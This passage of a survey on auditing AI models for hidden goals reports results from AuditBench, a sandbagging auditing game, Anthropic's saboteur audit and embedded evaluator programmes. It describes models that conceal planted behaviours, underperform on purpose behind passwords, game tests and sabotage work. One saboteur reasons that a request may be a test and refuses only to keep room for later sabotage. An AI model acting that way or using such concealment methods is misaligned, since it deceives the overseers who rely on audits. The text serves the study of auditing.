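| Any of the three formats, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Raw text, with prompts written by an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| User's message, with prompts written by an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, with prompts written by an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
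| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The formats made no difference until an auxiliary model supplied a wide range of prompts. Without that help, the agent never tried raw text in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could choose the target's opening words, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway.

The target's training affected the agent's success even more than the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. Its success rate fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and received the stronger concealment training. On those models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

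The raw-text tool found 83% to 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents. This fits how those models were trained, because a model that continues raw text tends to produce text similar to its training text, which gives an auditor an indirect look at the training data. The tool should help much less with a goal that no document describes.

Asking a model to write the user's message can reveal a trigger in a similar way. With ordinary chat, the agent rarely discovered the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to pose as one. When the target wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker concealment training. Other models may not reveal their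 triggers this way.

### Looking inside

White-box tools can pick up information that a model doesn't express, but they didn't consistently improve audits in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. The tools included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into interpretable features, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe that activity in words. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment.

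The agent struggled partly because it didn't know how to use the evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools can also distract the agent, as when models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have and it wasted time following these up.

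Petri's transcripts helped the agent find a model that gave in to users who were wrong, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But its successes fell from 60 to 37 of 64 on a model with strong views on animal welfare, because it relied on Petri's findings and explored less on its own. A more capable agent might use all these tools better, so the results are better evidence of what agents could do in early 2026 than of what the access could achieve.

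Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like these. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. If the audit would find it only 22% of the time, the chance falls to 8%. With false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance by less. AuditBench doesn't measure how often false alarms occur, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses.

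### Models that hide what they can do

The UK's AI Security Institute and its partners did include innocent models in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its true abilities. Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things, so a model that deliberately does badly could be released with too few. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The red team gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the blue team investigating them. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its full performance, which proved that it still had the ability.

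One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, deliberately underperformed only on hacking exercises in which it used tools.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal activity. It classified only one model correctly: Oak, which it suspected of sandbagging. It was also more than 90% sure that each of the three models that were not sandbagging was doing so, and it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was sandbagging.

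No set of prompts can expose a large model that gives exactly the same answers as a small one. Cedar imitated a small model imperfectly, but closely enough to avoid being exposed by prompts. Probes of its internal activity indicated deception on many tasks, and the team would have done somewhat better by relying on them. But they also reacted to double negatives from a model that wasn't deceptive, so the team didn't trust them.

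The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct example from a test restored its full performance on that test. This let the team catch Cedar and clear one innocent model. But the team also became less suspicious of Oak, so it ended up judging two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before it could retrain any model on the hacking exercises, which later analysis indicated would probably have exposed Oak.

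Retraining also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend retraining as a remedy more than as a test. A developer can train every model on a few correct examples without knowing which ones are sandbagging, much as a defender can remove some backdoors without finding them. But the examples have to come from the task in question, because training on other tasks didn't restore the hidden ability. The remedy therefore doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

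One blue team and five models are too few to establish a detection rate. Coin tosses would get two or fewer of the five right half the time. The game does show that a serious audit can fail badly, and that a red team can make models without hidden goals look as if they have them.

### Saboteurs who don't hide

An audit at Anthropic a month later did much better, but on models that were easier to catch. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to escape detection. They added two benign models and ran a lighter version of the audit Anthropic performs before a release.

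A researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to judge the five models from about 2,100 transcripts produced by Petri. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of more than 97% of being a saboteur and each benign model less than 50%.

The automated part of the audit would have caught only one saboteur on its own. Petri's summaries of individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the program combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report and average scores. Averages can hide rare behaviour, and some of these models egregiously sabotaged fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. The benign models also misbehaved more than Claude normally does, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

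In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur's chain of thought mentioned its hidden goal, noted that the request was possibly a test, and included the idea that refusing might give it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have judged it good behaviour. Treutlein and colleagues note that a model trained to hide its goal, or to behave well whenever a situation looked like a test, would be harder to catch.

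### What each kind of access is worth

The auditing methods ranked differently across the games. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but in the sandbagging game probes were more informative than prompts, and retraining was more informative still. The tasks differed in that AuditBench's models had to show their behaviour in some conversations, while Cedar's real ability never appeared in its answers without the password.

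| Access | Results in the games | Limit it relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | AuditBench: 35.5% with ordinary chat, 58.0% with the best tool. Sandbagging: mostly wrong | None, though better prompts are likelier to hit a trigger |
| Internal activity | AuditBench: up about seven points on the easiest models, down on those with stronger concealment. Sandbagging: real warnings mixed with false alarms | Evidence about untested inputs no longer has to come from outputs |
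| Retraining | Sandbagging: one example restored full performance, and the team got two of five right | Models with the same policy can respond differently to training |
| Training data | 2025 game: only the team without it failed | The evaluator has less need to guess where to look |

Moore's theorem about finite experiments applies only to an evaluator who sees nothing but inputs and outputs, so in principle it does not limit an evaluator with any of the last three kinds of access. But the evaluator still has to interpret what the extra access provides. A probe's reading is useful only if the evaluator knows what else could cause it, and a search of the training data works best if somebody put the goal there in recognisable form.

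### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

Evaluators mostly worry about goals that nobody planted. It is disputed whether auditing games are good practice for finding such goals, and there are reasons to think planted goals are easier to find and reasons to think they are harder.

Planting a behaviour usually takes only brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a goal that developed over the whole of training might be spread more widely. An auditor also has a fair chance of guessing a planted goal, because somebody could write it down, but a goal that arose in training may not match any short description. The models in the sandbagging game may have recovered their abilities so easily because their underperformance was a simple response tied to a password. Taylor and colleagues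 warn that a model which sandbagged for reasons of its own might resist retraining.

On the other hand, the red team had trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, so their chains of thought contained no plan to discover. A model that had to reason about when to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought, as one of Anthropic's saboteurs did. Ordinary training also has no red team choosing behaviours and tests to defeat a particular group of auditors.

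The training can distort the results in other ways too. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism* that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. They used a gentler method to retrain 80 small models that followed hidden decision rules. The originals had scored 86% as well as the unmodified model on a test of chat quality, and the retrained ones recovered much of the loss. The logit lens, a tool that reads off the words a model's middle layers point towards, became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models that recovered most. Among 19 other models with planted quirks, general knowledge correlated at 0.76 with how well this tool worked.

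So a tool that fails on a damaged model might succeed on an undamaged one. Tests can also overstate how well a tool works, because Wang and colleagues found that training on documents can leave traces in a model's internal activity that make its quirk unrealistically easy to read. The size of both errors is unknown for the models that companies release.

A success rate of 58% on 14 planted behaviours would predict the rate for real goals only if the 14 resembled a random sample of real goals, and nobody knows what such a sample would look like. The 3K/n limit on failure rates has the same weakness when nobody can say how much real use differs from the tests. An audit can't be proved sound by the number of planted goals it finds, although missing even one proves that it is unsound.

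Audits have found some behaviours that nobody planted. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an automated agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours and also noticed a "spiritual bliss" state that Claude models tended to drift into. This behaviour was strange but not concealed. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their audit of four ordinary models, but they had no known correct answer to check that result against.

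### What outside evaluators may inspect

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before then. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can assess.

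Evaluators had already begun to get more access to AI models by early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto a report.

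OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out for four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its successors' alignment or the company's controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

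1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

To assess these claims, the evaluators can examine selected models, copies saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems and the behaviours those systems flagged. Only the second claim is about tests. The third relies on records of real work, so test conditions don't have to resemble real use, but somebody has to recognise subversion in the records. The first could help with goals that no test has revealed if the evaluators can tell which goals a given reward would encourage, which the developers of the CoinRun agents could not.

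METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample saved copies of the model and read records of what the model did in training. Of the other two organisations, Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, and Transluce, a nonprofit, has a six-week pilot to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

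OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the work they will do.

Giving an evaluator more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was also restricted, though it is about how much AI speeds up the company's research and not about models' values. METR could state its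 main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers of such a report have to trust the evaluator's judgement because they can't check the reasoning.

### How laboratories word their conclusions

Laboratories usually combine audits with other evidence, such as the limits on what a model can do and the chance that monitors would notice misbehavior, and state a level of risk. They don't claim that an audit certifies a model's values. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Their evidence included Anthropic's audits, which had not found models trying to sabotage the company. Three months later, Treutlein and colleagues tested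 whether such an audit would catch a model that did try, and limited their conclusion to models that sabotage overtly.

A phrase like "very low" makes no claim about every possible input, so none of the impossibility theorems contradicts it. It is also hard to test, because it has no number attached and a reader can't tell how much of the confidence would remain if the audit were no better than AuditBench's agent was on the hardest models.

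Outside reviews raise some doubts about these judgements. METR (2026) reviewed the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
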